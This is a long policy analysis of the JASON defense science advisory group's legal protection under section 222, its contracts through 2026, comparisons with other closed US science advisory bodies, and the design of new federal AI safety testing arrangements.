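Under subsection (a), the secretary "shall seek to engage" the Jasons as advisers "on an ongoing basis" on science, technology and national security. This wording requires the secretary only to try. Congress could hardly have required more, since it cannot compel private scientists to advise the government. But a reluctant secretary can make a token effort, and critics would find it hard to prove that he had not tried. The secretary must also try to make the members available to any other federal agency that asks for JASON's help.

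Subsection (b) assigns the job to the Acquisition and Sustainment office rather than the Research and Engineering office, which had just let the contract lapse. The under secretary may choose a contract, a grant or another kind of agreement. The Pentagon had 120 days from the act's signing, until about mid-April 2020, to seek an agreement.

The arrangement must let agencies with national security responsibilities order their own studies. An agency that orders a study must pay for all of it, including a proportional share of the overhead. The Pentagon may pay some or all of the overhead, but only if the agreement allows it. The House and Senate negotiators said they expected one agreement covering many studies and open to other agencies, like the earlier umbrella contracts.

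The clause sets a minimum and does not forbid the Pentagon to admit other agencies, though a narrow reading could exclude civilian customers such as the Census Bureau. JASON kept its civilian customers in 2020, while the NNSA held the contract. That autumn, JASON advised the Census Bureau on analyzing confidential business data and the National Science Foundation on how large groups of satellites interfere with astronomy.

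The overhead rule has a larger effect on small customers. If agencies order *n* studies in a year, and each pays an equal share of the fixed cost of running JASON, the price of one study is

price = d + F / n

where d is the direct cost of the study and F is the yearly fixed cost. Suppose, in round figures, that F is $6 million and d is $200,000. With twelve studies, each costs $700,000. With four, each costs $1.7 million, about what the NNSA paid for each of its three studies in 2019. Every agency that leaves raises the price for the others, which may then leave too.

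The act's main protection is its limit on termination. The secretary must notify the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses, send them a report, and then wait 180 days. The report must contain:

- a summary of the studies JASON carried out over the previous four fiscal years, for the Pentagon and for other agencies;
- an analysis of what the arrangement cost the Pentagon over the same period;
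- a timeline for ending JASON's work or moving it elsewhere;
- an assessment of the effect on defense research, with a plan that names comparable sources of advice and compares their costs.

Nobody at the Pentagon is known to have done this work before the 2019 decision. If the Pentagon had filed its notice and report on 28 March 2019, the day of Hilton's letter, it could not have terminated the arrangement until late September, which would have saved that year's summer session. The secretary may classify the report, so the public might never learn the reasons for a termination.

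The act also requires the Pentagon to send the same committees a summary of JASON's spending and studies by 1 March each year, but the Pentagon does not have to publish it.

Congress does not seem to have changed any of this since 2019. The Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would replace some phrases in section 222, and the phrases it quotes match the text the negotiators agreed on in 2019. The bill cites earlier amendments when it changes other laws that Congress has already amended, but it cites none for section 222.

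### What the law leaves open

The termination clause does not cover the way JASON's contract ended in 2019. The act forbids the secretary to "terminate the arrangement" without notice, but it does not mention expiry or require a successor contract. On a plain reading, the Pentagon could again cancel the bidding for the next contract three days before the old one ran out, as Hilton did, without sending Congress a notice or a report.

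This is an interpretation of the text, not a legal ruling, and there is a case for a broader one. "Arrangement" could mean the continuing relationship with JASON rather than any single contract. Congress was also reacting to a contract's expiry, which Representative Cooper had called a termination, so a clause that excludes expiry would not cover the event that prompted it. But the Pentagon had publicly denied in April 2019 that it had terminated anything, so the drafters had good reason to expect a dispute over what counts as termination, and they still chose that word.

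Subsection (a) is a better basis for objecting to a deliberate lapse, because an office that let the contract expire and did nothing to replace it would no longer be seeking JASON's advice "on an ongoing basis". But the subsection sets no waiting period, reporting requirement or penalty. Congress would probably have to enforce the duty through hearings and the budget, because JASON is not a legal body that could sue and MITRE has no right to a new contract.

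The Pentagon could also keep the arrangement in force but order nothing under it, or again drop the program management order that every study depends on. Section 222 does not protect individual orders or set aside any money.

The act also does not settle the issue that split DARPA and JASON in 2002. Congress described JASON as "independent" and "private" but did not specify who chooses its members. A sponsor could still demand seats for its own candidates and, if JASON refused, let the contract expire. Congress also did not specify who sets the questions or who owns the reports.

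### The first budget and the 2021 contract

The Pentagon asked for no money for JASON in its fiscal 2021 budget, the first it sent to Congress after section 222 became law. The Federation of American Scientists (2020) reported that the House added $3 million for overhead and that the final defense authorization act included that amount. An authorization act only permits spending, and Congress must provide the money in a separate appropriations act.

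The omission was not necessarily defiance, since the budget was probably almost complete when section 222 became law in December 2019 and the NNSA was already paying for JASON. In January 2020, Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* described the extension as a way to keep the group going while the Pentagon worked to restore its old arrangement. But the Pentagon did not take over until almost a year after the April 2020 deadline. The law's "seek to" wording makes it hard to say whether the Pentagon broke it.

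Levinson (2020) reported in *Pentagon's Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition* that the Pentagon had confirmed in late November 2020 that it would invite bids. He calculated that JASON had cost an average of $6.6 million a year since fiscal 2014. His figures list all the spending up to 2018 under the Pentagon, probably because other agencies' money passed through its contract.

The Pentagon opened the bidding on 23 December, according to HigherGov's *JASON Recompete* (2020), part of a commercial database of federal contracts. Only non-profits and FFRDCs could bid. The Pentagon revised the invitation on 21 January 2021, one day before bids were due (SAM Daily, 2021). MITRE was the only bidder.

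The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted by Defense Daily, listed a contract ceiling of $46,980,753 and named the Acquisition and Sustainment office as the customer. The Pentagon committed no money when it signed. The announcement listed San Diego among the places of work, which suggests that the summer session would stay in La Jolla.

Federal Compass' *Defense Award* dates the contract to 31 March 2021, the day after the NNSA's contract ended. The first order took effect on 16 April, so there may have been a gap of about two weeks, though it would have been far less serious than the 2019 crisis.

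That first order, apparently for program management, is worth $30.7 million, two-thirds of the $46 million that agencies had committed under the contract by 2026. The orders for studies are much smaller. Agencies placed eleven between 9 June and 5 July 2022, which fits JASON's usual 10 to 15 studies a year. Six cost $205,100 each and two cost exactly twice that, so MITRE probably charges a standard price.

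A study that costs an agency about $200,000 is possible only because the separate management order pays for the secure building, the clearances and the staff, and perhaps for some of the members' time. The $3 million that Congress authorized for fiscal 2021 would have covered only about half of a year's management costs at the later rate. JASON has cost roughly $9 million a year in total under the 2021 contract, though much of the increase over Levinson's average is due to inflation.

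The studies have covered satellite networks, unconventional sensors, pulsed power and the aging of plutonium, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010*. So the NNSA again ordered work on its own weapons through a contract that the Pentagon controlled.

### The 2026 extension

Agencies could originally place orders until 31 March 2026, exactly seven years after the earlier contract expired. The Pentagon extended the deadline to 27 August. HigherGov lists the last change to the contract on 18 March, so the Pentagon probably made the extension at least 13 days before the original deadline.

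The records give two end dates, which refer to different things. Under the 2021 announcement, MITRE was expected to finish its work by 30 September 2026. The Pentagon's May 2026 notice gave 27 August as the contract's expiry date, after which agencies could no longer place orders.

The contract was also close to its ceiling. Earlier orders totaled about $45.3 million, which left room for only $1.7 million in new ones. On 24 February 2026 the database recorded a new one-year management order for MITRE, starting on 1 March, which HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026) values at up to $7,016,740. That order brought the total to $52.3 million, $5.3 million over the ceiling.

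The Pentagon therefore had to raise the ceiling. A competition covers only the amount that bidders competed for, so an agency that wants to give the winner more must justify in writing not inviting other bids. GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026) reproduces the notice, dated 10 March, in which the department "determined it was necessary" to raise JASON's ceiling. Federal rules normally give an agency 14 days after an award to publish such a notice, and this one appeared 14 days after the database recorded the new order. The notice does not include the new ceiling, but it must be at least $52.3 million if the order figures are right.

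The management order gives JASON protection that it lacked in 2019. The order runs until 28 February 2027, six months after the contract expires, and a contractor can normally finish an order placed before expiry. MITRE could therefore keep the group running through the autumn and winter even without a successor contract, although agencies could not order new studies. This depends on further funding, because the Pentagon had committed only $1.6 million of the $7 million when it placed the order.

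The Pentagon did all this without any known pressure from Congress. Section 222 may have helped by making JASON's survival official policy. But its clause on termination probably did not apply to a contract that was about to expire, and it would not have stopped officials from letting the contract lapse.

### Which office runs JASON

HigherGov is probably wrong to list the Research and Engineering office as the awarding office for both the 2021 contract and the new management order. That would mean JASON had already returned to the office that dropped it in 2019. Washington Headquarters Services, the Pentagon's purchasing arm, signed the contract, and the funding code in the same record belongs to the old acquisition, technology and logistics office. Congress had that office split in 2018 into Research and Engineering and Acquisition and Sustainment, so a database could match the code to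 either one. Federal Compass lists Acquisition and Sustainment, as the Pentagon did in its 2021 announcement.

The Senate's fiscal 2027 bill is better evidence because, in June 2026, it still proposed to move JASON from Acquisition and Sustainment to Research and Engineering. That would be unnecessary if the law had already changed. Officials may have shifted some of the daily work in advance, but there is no reliable evidence that they did.

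### The search for a successor

On 21 May 2026 the Pentagon asked which organizations could run JASON after MITRE's contract ended. It did so in a sources-sought notice, which an agency uses to gather information before inviting bids. Because of the "need for unbiased research" (G2Xchange, 2026), the Pentagon intended to consider only FFRDCs and university affiliated research centers, which are laboratories that universities run under long-term agreements with the Pentagon. Organizations had until 4 June to reply.

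The contractor's job is mostly logistics and security. According to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, the contractor must hold at least four meetings a year, arrange travel for about 70 members, draft proposals for the studies agencies want, and coordinate the final reports. Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026) adds that it must maintain a facility accredited for the most sensitive intelligence and manage clearances for the most restricted secret programs.

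In 2020, any non-profit with the right clearance could bid. The Pentagon now excludes non-profits that don't operate an FFRDC. MITRE still qualifies, as does IDA, JASON's first administrator, because both operate FFRDCs.

There is a sound reason for the limit, since the administrator handles secret briefings and drafts from many agencies, and a company that sells weapons or software to those agencies could profit from what it learned. But the limit does not make JASON's science more objective, because the administrator has no say over the science. FFRDCs and university centers also get much of their income from the Pentagon, so they are unlikely to defend JASON against it. Only one organization bid even when more kinds of organizations were eligible.

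In the previous competition, 98 days passed between the invitation to bid and the award date that Federal Compass gives. In 2026 the Pentagon had only 84 days left when the replies were due, and it had not yet invited bids or formally approved the restriction. A further extension for MITRE was therefore the most likely outcome. It is unclear whether the Pentagon extended the contract again or signed a successor before 27 August.

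### What the Senate bill would change

The Senate Armed Services Committee sent its defense bill to the full Senate on 15 June 2026. Section 213 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would amend section 222 if enacted.

| Subject | Section 222 since 2019 | Senate proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible office | Acquisition and Sustainment | Research and Engineering |
| Pentagon's share of overhead | All or part, if negotiated | The overhead and infrastructure costs JASON needs, if negotiated |
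| Other agencies | Must pay for their studies in full, with a proportional share of overhead | The Pentagon may arrange for regular customers to share the overhead |
| Annual reports to Congress | No end date | End after 2035 |
| Limit on termination | Notice, report and 180-day wait | No change |

The change in overhead would help occasional customers most. The Census Bureau, for example, might pay about $200,000 for a study instead of three or four times as much, because the Pentagon would no longer have to charge it for a share of the building and staff. More agencies might then order studies. The Pentagon could still ask regular customers such as the NNSA to contribute, but the bill would remove their obligation to pay. The proposal also keeps the phrase "if specifically negotiated", so the Pentagon would not have to cover the overhead either.

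If it did accept, JASON would depend even more on a single payer. One Pentagon office could hold both the contract, as in 2019, and most of the money for running the group.

There are good arguments for choosing the Research and Engineering office. It oversees the Pentagon's science, so it should have more questions for JASON than an office concerned with buying and maintaining weapons. It rescued the group in 2002 and sponsored it for 17 years, and Michael Griffin, who reportedly decided to drop it, left in 2020. But his successors could lose interest too, and the committee did not close the gap in the termination clause. Under the bill, the office would have to give Congress notice and wait 180 days before terminating JASON's contract, but probably not before letting it run out again. The committee could have fixed this in a few words, for example by forbidding the secretary to let the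 arrangement expire without a replacement.

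## How other science advisory bodies were closed

The government closed the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and the Naval Research Advisory Committee in 2019. In January 2026, the Pentagon merged the Defense Science Board, its senior panel of technical advisers since 1956, with a younger board to create a new advisory board for its Research and Engineering office. Each of these four bodies depended on one source of money, and none chose its own members as JASON does. The Senate bill that would return JASON to the Research and Engineering office would also write the new board into law, according to Aerospace America, but a failed vote had stalled the bill by August 2026.

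### The President's Science Advisory Committee, 1973

President Eisenhower set up the committee after Sputnik. *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, an appendix to Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*, describes how it worked. Eighteen scientists and engineers served staggered four-year terms and met in Washington two days a month. The president chose them and could dismiss them all, and the White House paid for them. His science adviser chaired the meetings with the help of a small staff, the Office of Science and Technology. The committee was meant to check the advice of agencies that had their own programs to defend.

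Its best-known conflict with a president concerned the supersonic transport, an airliner that would fly faster than sound. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the same book, traces the project from 1963, when President Kennedy proposed a 350,000-pound plane. By 1969 the design weighed 750,000 pounds. The heavier plane would make a louder sonic boom, the shock wave that people on the ground hear as an explosion. Kennedy had wanted the boom's pressure to stay below 2 pounds per square foot during acceleration, and had compared 2.5 pounds to nearby thunder. The new design would produce 3.5 pounds. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration had tested much weaker booms on Oklahoma City, eight times a day for five months, and only 73 percent of the residents polled thought they could learn to tolerate them.

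President Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic transport when he took office in 1969. A committee of senior officials found little to recommend the plane. Richard Garwin, a Jason and a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, led the other review, by a panel of outside experts. It advised the government to end the development contracts and withdraw its support. Nixon went ahead with the plane that September, saying he wanted the United States to lead the world in air transport, and the administration kept the reports confidential. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, told a congressman that it would be unfortunate if people thought Garwin's report highly critical.

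Garwin then testified to Congress against the project, and *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"* lists both his testimony and the report. Congress ended the funding in 1971, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars. The same year, in a lawsuit over Garwin's report, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Office of Science and Technology was subject to FOIA. But later courts based the consultant corollary on a footnote in that ruling, and the Department of Agriculture used the corollary to withhold JASON's crop study.

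Nixon abolished the Office of Science and Technology through *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973*. In his message to Congress, reprinted with the plan in the 2010 United States Code, he said that the agencies had become better at managing research, that the White House staff should be smaller, and that the National Science Foundation could take over the office's work. The message did not mention the President's Science Advisory Committee, which ended at the same time. Nixon said he would rely mainly on the Department of Defense for advice on military technology, which removed an outside check on the department with the most expensive programs.

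Critics blamed the closure on dissent over the airliner and over missile defense, which Garwin and Bethe had criticized in *Scientific American* in 1968. A Ford administration paper, now in the Ford Library, partly supports them. It described the Office of Science and Technology as a "special pleader" for scientists that often became the president's critic. But the paper was explaining a decision by Nixon, Ford's predecessor, and its criticism was of the office rather than Garwin. Nixon was also cutting other parts of the White House at the time, including its space council and emergency planning office. Dissent was probably one reason among several.

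Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation, also took on the job of science adviser. In August 1974, three weeks after Nixon resigned, the president of the National Academy of Sciences wrote to the new White House that most knowledgeable people considered this arrangement insufficient (Ford Library, 1974). Congress created the Office of Science and Technology Policy in 1976, and a later president revived the advisory committee under a different name.

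### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1995

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to avoid depending on the executive branch for technical advice. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, formed its board, which appointed the director and approved the studies. Congressional committees proposed the subjects. The office's staff supervised the work, with help from universities and private research organizations, and published most of the reports.

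This design protected the advice better than JASON's in one important way, because no single official could choose the experts or bury their findings. But all of the office's money, about $22 million in its last year, came from Congress's own budget. Republicans won control of both houses in November 1994 and promised to cut Congress's spending on itself. They argued that the office duplicated the work of the Congressional Research Service, the General Accounting Office and the National Academies, and that its studies, many of which took more than a year, often arrived too late to affect a vote. Congress stopped funding its operations, and it closed in September 1995.

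Critics of the closure blamed it on hostility to unwelcome findings. In the 1980s the office had published reports doubting that President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the plan to shoot down missiles from space, could protect the whole population. Some Republicans never forgave it, which probably made the office an easier target. But the new majority also cut the staff of House committees by about a third, so it did want to save money. Nor was the vote simply a partisan attack on science, since Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, led the unsuccessful effort to save the office.

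Nothing replaced the Office of Technology Assessment at first. The General Accounting Office, now called the Government Accountability Office, began experimenting with similar studies in 2002 and set up a permanent science and technology team in 2019. The 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment is still in force, so Congress could reopen it by funding it, but has not done so in three decades.

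### The Naval Research Advisory Committee, 2019

A 1946 law provided for the Naval Research Advisory Committee, which advised the Navy's civilian secretary and senior officers, according to the Office of Naval Research's *Naval Research Advisory Committee*. The Navy appointed its members and paid its costs. On 21 February 2019 the under secretary of the Navy, Thomas Modly, ordered officials to close the committee and the policy panel to which it belonged. The Department of Defense's official notice, *Termination of the Secretary of the Navy Advisory Panel* (2019), gave no reason. It appeared on 29 March, the day after Hilton cancelled the bidding for JASON's contract.

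The committee had recently reported serious problems at the Naval Research Laboratory, which helped to develop GPS. The secretary had asked for the assessment in 2018, and the interim report that November found leaking buildings in "incredibly poor condition" and no strategic plan for the laboratory's science. It also found that senior naval leaders had little contact with the laboratory, though they told the committee that the country was losing ground in science. The Navy refused to release the report, calling it "pre-decisional". Aftergood (2020) published its findings in *Navy Lab's Future Is At Risk, Report Warns*, using a copy he had obtained elsewhere, and concluded that the Navy had "eliminated the messenger".

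The timing fits his suspicion, since Modly acted only three months after the report, but other evidence points to an administrative cause. A Navy official told FAS that an earlier effort to reduce the number of advisory committees had turned the scientists into a subcommittee of the policy panel, where they did not fit. When the Navy abolished the panel, it abolished the subcommittee too. The official knew of nothing the members had done to cause offense and said they "stay between the lines". The laboratory told Aftergood that it had worked with the committee and was carrying out many of the changes it had recommended, including a strategic plan. The Navy also asked for money to repair the buildings. It probably would not have taken so much of the committee's advice if it had wanted to punish the members for their criticism.

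For more than four years the Navy had no direct replacement for the old committee. In September 2023 it announced a 17-member Science and Technology Board, chaired by Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary (U.S. Navy, *SECNAV Establishes DON Science and Technology Board*, 2023). The new board had a broader remit that included business management, and it served at the Pentagon's discretion. In April 2025 the secretary of defense ordered the dismissal of almost all members of such boards.

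### The Defense Science Board, 2026

In March 2025 the Pentagon began a 45-day review of all its advisory committees, including those outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Each sponsoring office had to explain on one page how the committee's advice had helped the country and matched the president's goals, and recommend whether to keep, merge or end the committee. In April the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the committees' members. In *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (Department of Defense, 2025), he said the department needed "fresh thinking to drive bold changes". His deputy could keep individuals whose work was essential. According to *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members* (Maher, 2025), the order spared committees whose members the president or Congress appoints.

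The Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board therefore lost most or all of their members nine months before they merged. The Defense Science Board had up to 40 members and wrote detailed technical studies. In the early 1970s most of its members came from defense industries, but it later drew on a wider range of experts. The Defense Innovation Board, created in 2016, had up to 20 members and gave broader advice, mostly from the technology business. In 2020 it persuaded the Pentagon to adopt ethical principles for artificial intelligence. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy left those principles out, according to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026).

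Hegseth approved the merger on 29 January. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, said in *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) that the merger was meant to end an "alphabet-soup era of indecisive overlapping groups". Critics objected more to the context than to the merger. Defense One noted that the administration was also cutting money for university research and the staff who oversee weapons testing. Stan Soloway, who once served on another Pentagon advisory board, told Aerospace America that the two boards had played different roles and that success would depend on how the department combined them.

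### The new board's rules, members and work

The new body is the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board. The Department of War's *Charter* (2026), filed on 25 February, allows the secretary or deputy secretary to appoint up to 40 members for terms of one to four years, but each appointment must be renewed annually. Members are unpaid apart from travel expenses. They work only on tasks assigned in writing by the secretary, the deputy secretary or the under secretary for research and engineering, and they report through the under secretary. The charter estimates the cost at $7,077,675 a year, almost exactly the maximum value of JASON's latest one-year management order. The board ends on 25 February 2028 unless the Pentagon renews it.

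The Pentagon had appointed 18 members by early February and 33 by the summer. The Department of War's published list includes far more former officials, retired officers and investors than university scientists. At least ten members held senior posts in the first Trump administration, including Christopher Miller, an acting secretary of defense, and David Norquist, a deputy secretary. Anastasio, the former Los Alamos director who responded to JASON's 2009 study, is also a member. The chairman, Milan Nikolich, works at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the Pentagon. He was a senior official in the Research and Engineering office from 2018 to 2020, including when it dropped JASON, though nobody has publicly linked him to that decision.

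These members know how the Pentagon works, which makes them useful on questions such as how it buys software. But they are less obviously independent. Members who depend on annual renewal and may hope to return to government have more reason to avoid offending the secretary than a tenured professor chosen by JASON has.

The board first met on 12 to 14 May 2026 in Huntsville, Alabama. The session was closed because it dealt with classified matters, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). The board's first task came from Congress, which wanted to know whether the missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific should join the Pentagon's official list of major test ranges. The second is to improve how the department delivers software. The board is not known to have published a report on either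 subject, and the Research and Engineering office did not answer Aerospace America's questions about the board's work.

### The case for closing advisory bodies

Complaints that advisory bodies duplicate each other's work are often fair. In the early 1970s the National Academy of Sciences alone supervised nearly a thousand committees, and *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations* mentions one that advised the Agriculture Department on dog nutrition. Committees need staff, and officials who receive several reports on one subject can choose the one they like. Mac Thornberry, a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee who also served on the Defense Innovation Board, told Aerospace America that both of the Pentagon's boards "merely give advice" and that the best arrangement was whichever helped decision makers most.

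On a disputed technical question, an outside adviser can be useful because it duplicates others' work. JASON's 2009 study was valuable because it examined a question the weapons laboratories had already studied and reached a different conclusion. When the Department of War announced the appointments, it promised that the single board would speak with "one voice", but such a board may settle disagreements before the secretary hears about them.

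Slowness is a stronger objection. A two-year study is of little use to a legislator who must vote before it is finished. JASON usually avoids this problem by working to a fixed summer timetable, although its first full study of plutonium aging since 2006 came almost eight years after the Senate asked for one. Merging two boards does not speed up their work unless the Pentagon also changes how it assigns and reviews their studies. The Science, Technology, and Innovation Board is still too new for its speed to be compared with that of its predecessors.

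Nixon's argument that the agencies by then had their own scientists was also true, and is truer today. Staff scientists can follow a program for years and do not need a week of briefings to understand it. An official with an expert down the corridor may have little need for a panel that meets four times a year. But staff scientists work for the managers whose programs they would have to criticize. Garwin's panel could recommend ending the supersonic airliner partly because none of its members needed the project to continue.

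The government seems to have closed some of these bodies too quickly. It rebuilt a White House science office within three years and a Navy science board within five, though the gap left by the Office of Technology Assessment lasted much longer. Although officials evidently managed without each body for a time, so the advice was not indispensable, they created something similar in all three cases.

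### Comparison with JASON

| Part of independence | President's committee | Office of Technology Assessment | Navy committee | Defense Science Board and successor | JASON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the experts | President | Director, under a two-party board | Navy | Secretary of defense | JASON |
| Who sets the questions | President and committee | Committees of Congress | Navy | Pentagon, sometimes Congress | Sponsor, after negotiation |
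| Access to secrets | Wide | Where a study needed it | Where a study needed it | Where a study needs it | Where a task order needs it |
| Who controls the reports | White House | Its board, which published most | Navy | Pentagon | Sponsor |
| Who pays | White House | Congress | Navy | Pentagon | Several agencies, through one contract |

JASON has no advantage over other advisory bodies in access to classified information or control over its reports, and the Office of Technology Assessment was much better placed to publish. JASON's unusual strengths are how its members are chosen and how many agencies fund it.

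The Jasons choose their own members, which helped protect the group in 2025. Hegseth's review that year extended to committees outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act, but no Pentagon official had appointed the Jasons, so he had no appointments to end. They spent that summer studying plutonium. Hegseth could have tried to end their contract, but section 222 would have delayed him.

A legal basis did not protect the other bodies in the same way. Laws provided for both the Navy committee and the Office of Technology Assessment. The National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, has existed in law since 1950. The law still provides for the board, but Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* that its members received an email in April 2026 saying that their positions were "terminated,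 effective immediately".

Having many sponsors explains JASON's second rescue better than its first. In 2002 another Pentagon office rescued the group, and no customer outside the Pentagon is known to have offered to take over the contract. In 2019 the NNSA, one of those outside customers, rescued it.

The Office of Technology Assessment also had many customers, since it worked for committees in both houses of Congress. But they all relied on the same appropriation, and once Congress withdrew it, no committee could keep the office open alone. JASON's customers had separate budgets and could sign contracts, which mattered more than how many customers it had.

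A body with one sponsor can still last a long time. The Navy committee survived for 73 years and the Defense Science Board for about 70, both longer than JASON has so far. The Air Force's equivalent still exists and received 14 new members in 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Department of the Air Force appoints 14 members to Scientific Advisory Board*. A small body also has a better chance of being rescued. JASON was cheap enough for one agency to take on in 2019, and its members could wait for new funding because they had other jobs. The Office of Technology Assessment had a large full-time staff who needed other jobs as soon as the money stopped.

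## Independent AI safety expertise inside national-security agencies

The US government's main center for testing advanced AI is about as small as JASON, receiving $10 million a year to JASON's roughly $9 million. The center belongs to the Commerce Department, but by November 2026 it had no permanent director and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

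The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, also helps lead a secret review of how well AI models can hack. The weapons laboratories have helped test what models reveal about nuclear weapons. Private auditors are supposed to check AI companies' safeguards under a September 2026 White House accord. A new task force coordinates policy.

Commentators compare these arrangements with drug approval, crash tests for cars and export controls. The comparison with JASON is this report's own and is based on the design of the new bodies, since most are too recent to have much of a record.

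### The Commerce Department's center

The department created the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's laboratory for measurement and technical standards. In 2024 two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to let the institute examine major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every leading developer.

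In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which NIST (2025) described as the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. The Commerce Department complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. It also promised that AI systems would meet the government's national security standards, and told the center to coordinate with the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

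The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. President Trump ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed.

The center tests AI's ability to carry out offensive hacking and help develop weapons, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Outside experts can join as federal employees or guest researchers, or through non-profit organizations, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. The center therefore controls who joins, but the White House has shown that it can overrule the choice of director.

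In April 2026 the department hired Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarized in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had fought bitterly with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over supervising the center, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

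The Commerce center has no equivalent of the steering committee that let JASON refuse DARPA's candidates, so nobody inside it could have kept Burns in his post.

The center also publishes less than it did. In April it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and NIST published the findings. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped releasing reports on how safely particular models performed. NIST has since issued the center's guidance on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI, but the public cannot learn from general guidance whether a particular product is dangerous.

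Some results now reach the public through a company. In October 2026 Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, published a chemistry test it developed with the center. The test has 600 questions whose answers could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tried it on roughly 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67 percent right. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

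That is a useful finding, but Scale has a commercial interest in the subject. Meta, which develops some of the models such tests measure, bought almost half of Scale in 2025.

No known law protects the center the way section 222 protects JASON. Lutnick remade the center by announcement, and a later secretary could probably close it the same way.

### The National Security Agency's review

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the leading role in testing models for hacking ability to security agencies. The text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure with several steps:

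1. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberspace, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model has crossed it and is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
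4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as infrastructure operators can strengthen their defenses early.

NIST, the Commerce center's parent, is among the agencies to consult, but it does not run the test or make the decision. The order provides no new money and states that it does not authorize any compulsory license or approval for new models.

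The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework for testing AI models, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then federal agencies had been sued in connection with it, and the group Protect Democracy was among the framework's critics (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

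Participation is less voluntary than the order suggests. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes two months of informal review without published criteria. In that time the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited access to its GPT-5.6 model for two weeks. De Mooy thought the companies had probably judged that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

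The NSA director helps set the standard for AI models and also decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake. JASON has provided an outside second opinion on nuclear warheads.

### The weapons laboratories

Ordinary testers cannot tell whether an AI model has revealed a nuclear secret, because they do not know the secrets. Specialists at the NNSA and the weapons laboratories know them, and in 2024 they began questioning Anthropic's models to see whether the answers could help someone build a weapon.

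In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the NNSA and the laboratories to develop a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. The NNSA could not share its classified knowledge, and Anthropic did not want to share its customers' conversations. The NNSA therefore drew up a list of warning signs that it was allowed to share, and Anthropic tested the program on artificial conversations. It caught about 95 percent of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. These are the company's own figures from a preliminary test, and real users may be more inventive.

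In this case the company published, while the NNSA controls the classified results. For a time in 2026, the agency withheld even JASON's unclassified plutonium summary.

The laboratories are also customers of the companies they help to test. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for researchers at all three weapons laboratories. A national security memorandum of June 2026 strengthened these ties by directing the secretary of energy, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to help companies protect data centers and advanced AI, which the Congressional Research Service notes could include joint testing. The laboratories have strong reasons to keep weapons secrets out of commercial products, so these ties don't make their nuclear-risk tests of AI models unreliable. The ties do give them less reason to publicize a failure by a partner whose models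 they use.

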